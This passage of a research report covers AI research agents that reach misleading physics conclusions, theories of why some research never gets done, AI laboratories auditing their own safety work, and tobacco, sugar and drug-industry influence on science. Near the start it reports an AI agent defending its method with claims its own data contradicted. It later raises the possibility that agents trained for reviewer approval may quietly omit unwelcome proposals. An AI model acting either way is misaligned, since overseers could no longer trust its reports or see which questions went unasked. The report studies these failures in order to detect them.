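| Partly false background supplied | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| All episodes | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

The conference's online abstract for *Position* gives four of eight for the Gemini models. The full paper gives three, and counts another episode as an ordinary failure because its result failed a check on its own data.

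In the three open-question cases, the agents measured what share of the light arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At 10 metres from the detector, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light.

Eulig recalculated the share of light arriving in the first nanosecond and found the opposite, with 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. Electron events had about eight times as many photons, so a few late arrivals made the events last longer and most of their light look early. At 25 metres, where the amounts of light were similar, both averages were 0.51. Anyone who repeated the measurement at 10 metres would have confirmed the agents' numbers, but a physicist who relied on the agents' explanation at 25 metres would have been wrong.

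Checking for honesty didn't reliably catch the problem either. All five Opus agents that received partly false background information rejected the false part when their data contradicted it. One then defended its choice of measurement with claims that its data also contradicted.

Eulig proposes using an agent's explanation to predict what will happen under conditions that the agent did not use to support it, then running the simulation under those conditions. This check flagged four of the seven cases. The open-question cases needed a different check, which compares the agent's measurement with one that researchers already know is sound. That suits established physics but not a new problem.

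The evidence comes from one simulation, and Eulig classified the episodes himself. He also designed both checks after seeing the cases, so catching all seven doesn't show how many they would catch in new work. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong with an explanation, but a false explanation can pass under every condition researchers try.

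## Questions that never reach the research agenda

Reviewers can judge a study only if somebody has proposed it and carried it out. Social scientists have two accounts of why some studies never get that far. Sociologists of science describe research that people have asked for but not received. Political scientists describe issues that people don't raise because they expect trouble or expect nothing to change.

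### Research that somebody asked for

For decades, people living near the Shenango Coke Works, outside Pittsburgh, sent in questions, complaints and requests about its pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency has described coke-oven emissions as "among the most toxic of all air pollutants." Undark (2020) reports that the residents eventually got monitoring of some pollutants and a study that ran from 2005 to 2008, but still felt that nobody else cared.

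In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for gaps like this, where research is left unfunded, unfinished or ignored although social movements or other civic groups think it could benefit society broadly. Research is expensive, and powerful groups set the priorities of both public and private funders, so scientists tend to produce knowledge that suits those groups. Frickel and colleagues stress that this is only a tendency, because funders differ, powerful groups disagree with one another, and some projects need no grant.

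Their paper brings together four case studies, based mainly on interviews and on time spent with the people involved.

Jeff Howard studied a dispute around the Great Lakes about chlorinated chemicals, a family that includes DDT and PCBs. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a US–Canadian advisory body, wanted governments to presume the whole family dangerous and phase out most industrial uses of chlorine. The industry and federal officials insisted on judging each substance separately. But nobody had done this systematically, and nobody could have, because there were tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of products, by-products and breakdown products to test. Frickel and colleagues call such research "undoable science."

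Research on substitutes for chlorine was also missing, although scientists could have done it. Companies had spent about a century developing chlorine chemistry, which left few specialists and little money for alternatives.

Gwen Ottinger volunteered with two environmental groups, in California and Louisiana, between 2001 and 2003. Residents near refineries suspected that emissions were making them ill. Regulators who wanted a broad picture of air quality took 24-hour samples every sixth day, and Louisiana's legal limits applied to averages over eight hours or a year. Nobody was studying how short bursts of pollution affected people's health.

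An average can hide a short burst of pollution. Suppose the level of a chemical is normally 1 unit but rises to 50 for 20 minutes while a plant burns off gas. The 24-hour average would be about 1.7. A single burst would also have a five-in-six chance of falling on a day when nobody took a sample.

The residents used cheap devices called buckets to collect their own air samples over a few minutes. In 2001 activists reported that a sample taken near a refinery in New Sarpy, Louisiana, contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene. A state official rejected such comparisons because the limits applied to averages over longer periods. The activists had some success, partly because they used the same laboratory method as the regulators. In the town of Norco, where residents had recorded very high concentrations, Shell began an extensive monitoring programme in 2002. But Shell also measured long-term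 averages, so its programme could not show the effects of short bursts of pollution.

Sahra Gibbon spent several years studying a British breast cancer charity where environmental causes of the disease were neglected. The charity's supporters raised money for genetics and mostly thought that scientists should choose the topics, so no company had to discourage research on environmental causes. One supporter doubted that laypeople could contribute much to deciding what to study. Only a small, marginal part of the wider breast cancer movement saw the lack of environmental research as a gap.

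Joanna Kempner and her colleagues asked 41 researchers at prestigious US universities about work they avoided. One used mice and fruit flies but not primates, for fear of attacks by animal-rights activists. Some alcohol researchers wanted to test whether people with alcoholism could learn to drink in moderation, but said that political opposition had made the subject taboo. Kempner's team chose interviewees to show the range of such experiences, so the study does not measure how common they are.

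Money therefore explains only some of the gaps. The regulators Ottinger studied were already measuring the air, but their standard made the residents' question look irrelevant. The researchers Kempner studied mostly described unwritten rules they had learned by watching colleagues get into trouble.

Calling something undone science doesn't prove that anyone should do it. Animal-rights groups wanted less of some kinds of research, and Frickel and colleagues acknowledge that research one group considers missing can seem to another like a waste of money, or something worse. Three of their four cases concern health and the environment, and the researchers leave open how far the findings apply to other fields.

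### Why undone science is a known unknown

In *Undone science and social movements* (2015), David Hess, one of Frickel's co-authors, places undone science among the known unknowns, the questions that people know they cannot answer. A group has to notice a gap before it can complain about it, so undone science leaves out the unknown unknowns, the questions that nobody has thought to ask.

The concept therefore doesn't cover questions that nobody has thought of. Peter Wehling (2021), in *Why Science Does Not Know*, gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which chemists first made at the end of the 1920s. Companies began mass production in the 1930s after some assessment of the risks, and people valued the chemicals for their stability. No campaign group could have demanded a study of whether CFCs might rise into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys the ozone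 layer, because nobody suspected it.

In the earlier example of a model with twenty possible failures, an outside critic might point out several of the eight unstudied failures, but could not point out a failure that no one had thought of.

Wehling traces part of the explanation to Ludwik Fleck, a bacteriologist who wrote about scientific knowledge in the 1930s. Fleck argued that the long training that teaches scientists to recognise a pattern also makes them less able to see whatever contradicts it. If he was right, careful and honest scientists will miss some questions because they are well trained.

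Howard argues that important gaps in research can go unmentioned until someone challenges the mainstream of a field. A list of undone science therefore depends on how many critics a field has and how much they know about it.

### Issues that people keep to themselves

In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked who held power in New Haven, Connecticut. He looked at who got their way in decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. Different people prevailed in each area, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

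Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that Dahl had studied only the issues that came up for decision. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), they argued that power has a "second face", which people exercise when they sustain values and rules that keep an issue out of public debate. Those who benefit may not know that they dominate, because nobody has seriously challenged them.

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, define nondecision-making as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and political procedures. This differs from deciding not to act. A council that votes against smoke controls has made a decision, but it makes none if nobody proposes the controls because everyone can see that the proposal would fail and its author would suffer for it.

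Their example comes from a study of a small American town that its authors called Springdale. The school administrators had serious grievances, but rural values dominated the town, few of its leaders came from the professions, and by tradition the town settled every issue by unanimous vote. The administrators decided to keep quiet, so no town leader ever made a decision about their complaints.

Matthew Crenson's *The un-politics of air pollution* (1971) applied the idea to American cities. Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago adopted pollution controls in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. US Steel had founded Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson found that US Steel had hardly needed to oppose controls, because its reputation for power was enough to discourage people from raising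 the issue. When officials finally drafted a law, they took account of what they expected the company to accept.

Crenson also used interviews with leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution was less likely to become a political issue where industry had a reputation for power. This makes it harder to dismiss Gary as a special case, but the correlation could have other causes. For example, people in a city that depends on one employer might know about the smoke and still put their jobs first.

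Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Bachrach and Baratz's account still required a conflict, even a hidden one, between those with power and those with a grievance. Lukes added a third dimension of power, which shapes what people want or believe so that they never form a grievance. Wehling describes something similar in science. In an ethnographic study, June Jeon found that scientists often readily abandoned a topic once its funding ended. They told themselves that a mature scientist is always open to new problems, which made the financial pressure harder to see.

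| Account | Who knows about the missing question | Why nobody takes it up |
|---|---|---|
| Undone science | A group that has asked for the research | Funders or scientists have other interests, methods or priorities |
| Nondecision | People with a grievance that they don't voice | They expect to lose or to suffer for raising it |
| Lukes's third dimension | Possibly none of the people it affects | They have come to accept things as they are |

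Lukes's third dimension is the hardest of these to establish, because an observer has to claim to know people's interests better than they do. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that people without power usually see their mistreatment and talk about it among themselves while acting content in public. If Scott is right, many cases that look like the third dimension are nondecisions, and researchers could uncover them by gaining people's trust.

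### Observing something that did not happen

Nelson Polsby, who had studied New Haven with Dahl, thought researchers who studied such non-events faced an impossible task, because for every event there are countless alternatives that did not happen. Gary also failed to build an opera house, for example, and nobody would call that suppression. Polsby accepted that a researcher could study outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and didn't get, but not non-events that an outside observer had picked without regard to what residents wanted.

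Raymond Wolfinger argued in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971) that much of the evidence on nondecisions was difficult or impossible to collect, and that what researchers could collect did not support sensible conclusions about who held power. He also thought the definition had become too broad. By 1970 Bachrach and Baratz were using "nondecision" for any decision that thwarted a challenge to the decision-maker's interests, which seemed to him to include every time a decision-maker won. Their examples from Baltimore included a business association's support for racial integration, which they counted as a nondecision because it helped to sustain an existing ideological split between middle-class and militant Black residents.

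Richard Lee, the mayor of New Haven, set up a commission of prominent citizens that never vetoed his proposals. Dahl took this as a sign that the commission had little power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would oppose. The lack of vetoes fits both explanations.

Other evidence can help to choose between them. Wolfinger cites 1966 figures that put New Haven's urban renewal programme at about $790 per person, against an average of about $54 for all cities. This makes it harder to believe that fear of the commission was holding the mayor back. But it doesn't settle the matter, since the business leaders may have wanted redevelopment and objected to something else.

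Wolfinger's notes also contain a case in which powerful people stayed silent. A researcher in Seattle had identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of them favoured a proposed right-to-work law, which would have limited the power of trade unions, but were afraid to support it in public, and it failed. We therefore can't tell from silence by itself who is afraid of whom.

Knowing who benefits doesn't settle that question either. Lukes (2012), in *Power and Luck*, discusses the claim by rational choice theorists, who analyse politics as interaction between strategic actors, that researchers should distinguish power from luck. A steel company might profit from a city's silence without having caused it. Lukes thinks the rational choice view of power is too narrow, but the distinction is a useful warning against assuming that everyone who benefits is responsible.

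Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated the objection that nobody can observe a non-event. They replied that researchers can't observe the missing decision but can observe the grievance and the rules or values that suppress it. In Springdale, a researcher could learn what the school administrators wanted and how the custom of unanimous votes worked. This reply works best when people are willing to talk. Yet, as Wolfinger points out, Bachrach and Baratz later doubted that direct questions would help, because the people involved might not know what had happened or might want to hide it. Kempner's interviews suggest that this was too pessimistic, since the researchers she spoke to could describe the studies they avoided.

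Another way to find a non-event is to compare similar places. Wolfinger himself mentions this proposal, by the political scientist Andrew McFarland. East Chicago's 1949 law shows that an Indiana steel city could act on air pollution at that time, so Gary's inaction, unlike its lack of an opera house, needs an explanation.

Szymanski (2025), in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, asks why New Jersey built a stronger system of controls after the Second World War than Ohio, which had been a pioneer. Both states were densely populated, heavily industrial and anxious about their economies. The comparison alone does not explain the difference, so Szymanski looks at the institutions each state had inherited and how they shaped its bureaucracy. Someone who looked only at Ohio might have blamed its slow progress on the reputation of its industries.

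Comparison also fails to reveal a gap that every place shares. If no city in the 1950s had tried to control a particular pollutant, a researcher could compare all of them and find nothing missing.

Documents can show the motive that a comparison leaves out. A memo that rejects a study because its findings might be embarrassing is much stronger evidence than the study's absence. Historians have found such records in the internal papers of tobacco and sugar companies. But documents are likely to reveal mainly the clumsier cases. Bachrach and Baratz observed in 1962 that the most successful manoeuvres cannot be traced to any particular decision, and if no one raises an issue, there is no refusal for a historian to find.

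Undone science meets Polsby's test more easily than nondecisions do. Undone science is by definition research that some group has already asked for, so the observer does not have to pick it from countless alternatives. A nondecision meets the test only if a researcher can show that people privately wanted the issue raised. Lukes's third dimension of power may never meet it, because the people affected may not want anything different.

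Geoffrey Debnam, in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), thought the idea of a nondecision was suggestive but confused because it lumped together covert control, in which someone secretly blocks an issue, and a general bias in a community's values and procedures. Crenson's comparison alone could not have distinguished between the two in Gary, since either could have kept an issue quiet for thirteen years. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because replacing the person responsible might end covert control but probably not a general bias.

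### A laboratory that funds, runs and judges its own safety research

None of these writers discussed AI companies, so applying their ideas to one is an inference. An AI laboratory may pay for its own safety research, employ the people and run the agents that do it, and decide whether the results justify releasing a model. In the Great Lakes dispute, critics outside the industry could at least propose a different research programme to governments. Critics of such a laboratory would have to persuade it to do research that might delay its own release.

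They would also know less about what to ask for. People in Avalon could smell the coke works, but outsiders usually can't examine a model before its release or see how the laboratory trained it. A public list of undone research on the model would probably be short, and the laboratory could easily mistake that for good coverage.

The laboratory's own standards could have the same effect as Louisiana's limits on benzene. Suppose it will release the model only if the model deceives users in fewer than 1% of short conversations. An outside tester finds that the model often deceives users near the end of ten-hour tasks. The laboratory could correctly reply that the result has no bearing on its limit. Every measurement would be sound, but nobody would have discussed whether short conversations were the right thing to measure.

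A researcher at the laboratory might think of a safety study that would delay the release by two months. She expects her managers to refuse, so she proposes one that takes a week. Her managers never have to reject the longer study, and they may sincerely believe they have never blocked a safety study. An auditor who read every proposal and rejection would find nothing wrong.

AI agents could produce the same pattern without fear or resentment. If training rewards an agent for proposals that reviewers approve, the agent may make fewer proposals of the kind they dislike. Bowkis and colleagues worry that errors in AI research will concentrate where reviewers are least likely to notice them, and the same could happen with missing questions. Questioning the agent might not reveal these gaps, because it might never have generated the missing proposals.

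There are good reasons not to assume the worst when a laboratory omits a study. The laboratory has strong reasons to look for dangers, since a serious accident would harm its business as well as other people. It also has limited time, and most of the studies it omits are probably less useful than the ones it runs. Polsby's objection also applies here. Anyone can name a thousand experiments that a laboratory did not do, so a missing study is evidence of a problem only if there was a reason to expect it.

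The replies to Polsby suggest some ways to find such reasons. The laboratory could record which proposals it rejected or researchers withdrew, and why. It could also let an outsider ask its staff, in confidence, which studies they had considered but never proposed. Kempner's work shows that scientists will answer such questions, although one refused to speak until the interviewer proved she was not an animal-rights activist. Employees may worry more than university researchers about what happens to their answers.

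Auditors could also compare laboratories. If one tests how its models behave over several days and another doesn't, the second should be able to explain why not. But laboratories hire people with similar training and use many of the same benchmarks, so they may all neglect the same question, which the comparison would then miss.

Even a question that reaches the research agenda may not be answered in time. Wehling notes that identifying undone science doesn't mean scientists can do the research before a political decision is due. The chlorine dispute was an extreme case. Frickel and colleagues argue that calling for more studies of individual chemicals helped to support a system that could never study them all. The International Joint Commission responded by treating the chemicals as a class.

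A laboratory that can't test every kind of long, unattended task before release could similarly restrict all such tasks and allow each kind only after somebody has shown that it is safe. This would protect people from some failures that nobody had studied, but it would also block harmless uses. The chlorine industry objected similarly to the commission's approach, arguing that each product had its own properties and needed its own assessment.

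## How tobacco, sugar and drug companies steered research

Many of the records that tobacco and sugar companies kept of the research they funded are now in public archives. These records, and the trials that drug companies have published, show how a sponsor can influence what a field concludes without anyone faking a result. A sponsor can fund some questions and neglect others, stop funding a study when its findings become unwelcome, or test its product against a rival's under conditions that favour its own.

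### Paying scientists to study other causes

In the early 1950s several studies linked smoking to lung cancer. American cigarette companies responded in 1954 by setting up a joint research committee, which they later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Its first scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, thought that heredity played a large part in cancer. The council gave grants to respected university scientists, and much of the work it funded had little to do with cigarettes.

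R.J. Reynolds, one of the largest cigarette companies, also funded research of its own choosing in the 1970s and 1980s. *Have Corporations Captured Social Science Research through Donations?*, a History News Network excerpt from an essay in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, puts the cost at more than $45 million. Scientists at universities such as Harvard and Yale used the money to study environmental toxins, genetics, stress and personality as possible causes of cancer and other degenerative diseases.

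Much of this research was probably sound. Genes and toxins cause some cancers. One of the company's grants went to Stanley Prusiner, who won a Nobel Prize in 1997 for his work on prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases. Another laboratory could have repeated these experiments and found no errors.

Studies that are each sound can together give a misleading picture of a field. Suppose a field has 100 studies on the causes of lung cancer, and 60 of them concern smoking. A sponsor then pays for 200 sound studies of genes, stress and pollution. Smoking is now the subject of 20% of the studies instead of 60%, although nobody has contradicted any of the original 60. A specialist who read all 300 would still conclude that smoking matters most, but a juror who heard that scientists were investigating dozens of possible causes might not.

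In the 1980s, tobacco companies funded research on indoor air quality and presented the findings to legislators to argue that other pollutants were more harmful than second-hand smoke.

The essay goes further and argues that R.J. Reynolds distracted scientists from the most effective ways to protect people's health. This is harder to establish. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the company's later grants could not hide that from researchers. The total and the list of topics also don't show what research was lost, because we don't know what the scientists would have studied without the money. Prusiner, for example, would probably have looked for other funding for his work on prions instead of switching to cigarettes.

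The evidence that the sugar industry influenced research on tooth decay is somewhat better. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) draws on 319 documents from the files of a chemist who advised the industry's research foundation. The industry could not plausibly deny that sugar damages teeth, so it promoted research on ways to reduce the damage other than eating less sugar, such as enzymes that break up dental plaque and a vaccine against decay. In 1971 the US National Institute of Dental Research launched a programme against tooth decay. Its first call for research included 78% of a report the industry had submitted.

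This shows that the industry's priorities entered a public research agenda almost unchanged. The institute might have chosen similar priorities anyway, because many dentists doubted that people would give up sugar, and a vaccine would have been valuable if it had worked. But research on eating less sugar was the obvious alternative, and a sponsor that sells sugar had no reason to suggest it.

### The Harvard review of sugar and heart disease

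In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, the sugar industry's research body, paid for a review of the evidence on diet and coronary heart disease. Three Harvard nutritionists, Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare, wrote it, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published it in 1967. They singled out fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of heart disease and played down the evidence against sugar.

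*Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) reconstructs the foundation's part in the review from its internal papers. The foundation paid $6,500 (about $50,000 in 2016 money), set the review's aim, supplied articles for the authors to consider, and received drafts. The published review did not disclose the foundation's payment or involvement.

In *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018), the historians Johns and Oppenheimer replied that Kearns and her co-authors had misread the order of events. Hegsted's group had just finished an experiment in which saturated fat raised people's cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had funded that experiment, and the result was unfavorable to butter. The sugar industry heard about the findings and then paid the same scientists to review the literature and develop their ideas.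 On this account, the sugar industry found researchers who already agreed with it rather than changing anyone's mind, a pattern that philosophers call industrial selection.

The historians also argued that the review was ordinary for its time. Food companies funded scientists on both sides of the debate, and journals did not yet require authors to disclose such funding. The American Heart Association already advised people to eat less saturated fat, and the theory that sugar caused heart disease had much less support. "There was no 'smoking gun,'" they wrote, according to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), a press release about their article.

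Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Glantz (2018) replied in a letter to *Science*, *The sugar industry's influence on policy*. They said the Harvard authors had used a double standard, and that Hegsted's willingness to displease the dairy industry had no bearing on whether his review of sugar was fair. They also denied having concluded that the review changed the course of dietary science and policy.

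Johns and Oppenheimer answered the second point by quoting what members of the team had told journalists, including that the review helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades." UCSF's own announcement, *Sugar Papers Reveal Industry Role in Shifting National Heart Disease Focus* (2016), made a similarly strong claim in its title. The documents show what the foundation wanted and paid for, but they don't support such strong claims about the review's influence. That would require evidence about the scientists and officials who read it.

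The disagreement about the double standard is partly about two separate questions. Readers can check whether the authors judged the evidence on sugar more harshly by comparing how they treated similar flaws in different studies, and the authors' past record doesn't affect the answer. Their record is relevant to the second question, whether the money caused the harsher treatment, because authors who already doubted that sugar was harmful might have written much the same review without being paid.

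*The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, a 2025 history, also complicates the historians' account. It reports that the industry had quietly funded Stare since 1944, and that from the same year it had funded Ancel Keys, the best-known advocate of the theory that fat causes heart disease. The foundation had therefore had a relationship with Stare for about twenty years when it commissioned the review. But at least one of the early projects at Harvard concerned tooth decay, and an early payment doesn't prove that a scientist's later views depended on it.

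A reader in 1967 could trust much of the review. Saturated fat does raise cholesterol, as Hegsted's group had found at a sponsor's expense. But the reader could not tell, even by checking each cited study, that a sugar company's representatives had chosen the review's question and suggested some of the reading.

### The rat study that lost its funding

The foundation also paid for experiments. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) describes one that the foundation called Project 259. Some earlier studies had found that sugar and starch affected the fats in animals' blood differently, and the foundation's research director, John Hickson, suspected that gut bacteria were responsible. Between June 1968 and September 1970, the foundation gave W.F.R. Pover, a biochemist at the University of Birmingham, $29,304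 (about $188,000 in 2016 dollars) to test the idea.

Pover used rats that lived in sterile isolators and had no gut bacteria. If gut bacteria turn sugar into triglycerides, a type of blood fat, these rats should have low triglycerides on a sugary diet and higher levels on the same diet once they acquire bacteria.

In August 1970 he reported that the first half of the prediction had held. Germ-free rats on a high-sugar diet had much lower triglycerides than rats on ordinary feed, and the two groups' results did not overlap. He expected the second half of the experiment to take about 18 weeks, but the funding would last only about six more weeks at most.

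Preliminary work had already shown, unexpectedly, that the urine of rats on ordinary, starchy feed contained more of a substance that blocks the enzyme beta-glucuronidase than the urine of rats fed sugar. Other researchers had linked high levels of this enzyme to bladder cancer. In a 1969 report, the foundation called the rat finding one of the first demonstrations of a biological difference between rats fed sugar and rats fed starch.

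In September 1970 Hickson told industry executives that the value of Project 259 was "nil." The foundation had supported the work for 27 months but declined to pay for the final 12 weeks. Pover hoped to find money elsewhere, but Kearns and her co-authors found no published results.

The findings were tentative. The ordinary feed contained cereal, soybean, fish and yeast, so it differed from the sugary diet in many ways, and Pover had not yet tried the starch diet, which would have been a cleaner comparison. In a section heading, the 2017 paper claims that the project "links sucrose consumption to cancer," which is stronger than the evidence. The rats' urine differed in its effect on an enzyme, but the surviving summaries mention no tumours.

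Kearns and colleagues think it is plausible that the foundation stopped the project because of what it was finding, and they have some circumstantial evidence. Under a 1958 American law, the government could remove a food from its official list of foods regarded as safe if the food caused cancer in animals. In October 1969 it removed cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar, because rats that ate large amounts had developed bladder tumours. The sugar industry had seen this happen to a competitor, so it had an obvious reason to worry about bladder cancer.

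There is also an innocent explanation. Equipment had arrived late, and the foundation, which originally agreed to 15 months, had already paid for an extra year. Hickson gave his verdict while the foundation was changing its structure and reviewing all its projects. An impatient sponsor might have said "nil" about a slow project whatever the results. However, Kearns and her co-authors found no sign that the foundation doubted the quality of the work, and 12 more weeks would have cost little compared with what it had already spent.

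They acknowledge that nobody knows why the results never appeared. Pover may have failed to find another funder, or he may have finished and had nothing he could publish. Either way, someone assessing the evidence on sugar in 1975 had no paper to check and no sign that one was missing.

Other industries have acted much as the foundation did. Kearns and her co-authors cite earlier work showing that tobacco companies studied the health effects of smoking, often decades ahead of other scientists, and did not publish results that hurt their case. Drug companies have left unfavourable antidepressant trials unpublished. Project 259 differs in that the sponsor ended the work before there was a complete result to hide.

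### Choosing the rival's dose

In the 1990s, drug companies released a series of new antipsychotics, which treat schizophrenia. They ran trials that randomly assigned patients to their own drug or a competitor's. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues examined whether the winner depended on who paid for the trial.

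The researchers found 42 reports of such trials, 33 of which had drug-company funding. In the abstracts of 30 of these, they replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and removed the doses. Two doctors who did not know the sponsors then rated which drug each abstract favoured, on a six-point scale. The doctors agreed on the winner every time. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%), including 19 of the 21 from peer-reviewed publications.

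If each drug had an even chance of winning, the sponsor's drug would win 27 or more of 30 trials only about four times in a million. A lopsided record alone doesn't show bias, since a company with a better drug has more reason to pay for a comparison. But trials comparing olanzapine with risperidone also reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them, and those conclusions can't both be right about which drug is better overall.

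Heres and colleagues then read the full reports to find out how this could happen. One likely cause was the dose of the competing drug:

| Drug | Evidence on the dose that works best | What some trials did | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risperidone | 4–8 mg a day, with more side effects and no extra benefit above that | Allowed up to 12 mg | Makes the drug harder to tolerate |
| Olanzapine | 20 mg a day was the most effective dose | Stopped at 15 mg | Makes the drug look weaker |
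| Clozapine | Up to 600 or even 900 mg a day in patients whom other drugs had not helped | Kept the average below 400 mg | Makes the drug look weaker |

Risperidone's manufacturer used 2–6 mg in some of its trials, while competitors consistently used higher doses. Both sets of trials could be accurate if risperidone does well at a moderate dose and badly at a high one. It would be a mistake to conclude from either set that one drug is simply better.

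Companies could gain an advantage in other ways. Doctors have to increase doses of risperidone and clozapine gradually but can start olanzapine at a full dose, so a short trial may end before the slower drugs have had time to work. Because risperidone had been in use for years when some of its competitors arrived, a trial might include patients who had already tried it without success, and reports seldom said whether such patients could take part. Some researchers counted a new drug as no worse than its rival even if it achieved only about 60% of the rival's effect. Others chose a question with a predictable answer, such as whether a drug known to cause little weight gain causes less than one known to cause a lot.

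Authors also often presented in detail the results that favoured the sponsor and put the others in a sentence at the end, or left them out. One abstract gave full details of the sponsor's advantage on movement-related side effects but no statistical comparison for the side effects on which the sponsor's drug did worse.

Heres and his co-authors called most of the biases subtle and did not accuse companies of deliberately misleading anyone. They also said their explanation was speculative, because only repeating a trial without the suspected flaw would show whether the flaw had changed its result. They praised the sponsored trials for their randomisation, data management and audits, which were often better than those of independent studies. Some independent trials had as few as nine patients in a group.

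A later pooled analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, suggests that the data were better than the contradictory abstracts. It combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants and measured the change in symptoms. Olanzapine was more effective than risperidone, quetiapine and two other drugs, and risperidone was more effective than quetiapine. Allowing for sponsorship made little difference to these rankings. Clozapine was more effective than risperidone when given at more than 400 mg a day, which fits the complaint about trials that used less. The analysis was possible because several competing companies had paid for trials and published comparable measurements. If one company had sponsored every trial, there would have been no opposite conclusions to raise suspicion.

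An AI company could gain a similar advantage without intending to. Its staff might spend weeks adjusting the instructions for their own model and then test a competitor's model with its default settings. Anyone who re-ran the comparison would get the same scores.

### Good marks for quality, favourable results

The sponsors' advantage extends beyond antipsychotics. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and his co-authors, pooled comparisons of industry-funded and other studies of drugs and medical devices from 75 papers. They wrote it for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence.

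Industry-funded studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies did, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded studies would. Industry-funded studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. Lundh's team rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers had usable data on harmful side effects, and the estimate was too uncertain to interpret.

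The sponsored studies did not look worse than others on the usual checks. Reviewers found no difference in how well researchers had randomised patients, hidden the next patient's assignment from staff, followed patients up or reported all planned outcomes. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Their conclusions matched their own results less often, but only six papers had examined this.

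The team inferred that industry sponsorship introduces a bias that standard checklists can't detect. Heres's examples suggest that the dose of the competitor's drug may be one source. Reviewers use the checklists to judge whether researchers ran the comparison fairly, but a trial that sets this dose too high can pass every item. To catch the problem, a reviewer has to know enough about the drug to question the dose. Heres and his co-authors proposed that companies ask the competitor to suggest the dose for its own drug.

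### What the pattern can show about cause

Lundh's team concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but sponsors were not assigned to studies at random. Companies know their products well and may mostly pay for trials they expect to win, which would produce part of the difference even if every trial were fair. Contradictory trials of the same two drugs are harder to explain this way, so the psychiatry trials are stronger evidence of bias than the overall average is.

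The same difficulty affects evidence about the choice of questions. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, searched the literature in every field for studies of how industry funding affects what scientists investigate. They found 36, which used three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Number of studies | What they found | What remains uncertain |
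|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of topics by funder | 19 | Industry favours work on products and activities that companies can sell | Whether the money changed anyone's topic |
| Internal company documents | 7 | Companies promoted topics that supported their legal and policy positions | Whether the plans worked, and how typical these companies were |
| Surveys and interviews | 10 | Researchers generally knew that sponsors could influence priorities | Whether they noticed it in their own work |

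The counts can't show whether industry funding leads scientists to study products. Suppose 50 of 100 scientists already study products, and companies fund 40 of those 50. All of the industry-funded scientists then study products, compared with 10 of the other 60 (17%), even though no scientist has changed topic. Government funders may also leave product research to companies because companies will pay for it, which could be a sensible division of labour. To separate these explanations, researchers could follow the same scientists before and after they received industry money, or compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one.

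People who study university research with other measures have reached much more favorable conclusions about industry. In *What, Me Worry?* (2021), the philosopher Bennett Holman compares two reviews of the subject, one from research policy and one from philosophy of science. Each review cites more than 100 works, and no work appears in both. Policy researchers mostly look at the number of papers and patents and the standing of journals, and they find that academics who work with industry produce more, at least until industry projects take up about a third of their work. Philosophers mostly study cases in which companies distorted research.

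Holman thinks both groups have an incomplete view, but that the policy researchers' measures can't reveal the harm. A count of papers includes sound studies of the wrong question as successes and omits studies that never appeared. The policy literature does contain one warning, that scientists with industry funding were twice as likely to refuse requests to share data or materials, or to delay publishing.

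The reason research is missing often matters less to someone deciding whether a product is safe than to a historian. The research on sugar was missing whether the foundation had persuaded scientists to avoid it or had simply funded others. The reason matters more when choosing a remedy. Fabbri and colleagues recommend that journals require fuller disclosure of funding and that governments pay for more independent research. Disclosure would have helped readers of the 1967 review, but Pover never published a paper in which he could have disclosed his funding.

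## How selective funding biases a field of honest researchers

Industrial selection can bias what a whole field believes, because companies fund more work by the scientists they already like. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) explains how this happens, using a medical disaster from the 1980s as an example.

### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

Heart attack survivors who have frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In 1979 the Harvard professor Bernard Lown suggested that drugs might prevent some of these deaths by suppressing the irregular beats. But he warned that the drugs could make the irregular beats worse, and his group treated only high-risk patients and judged the drugs by how many patients died.
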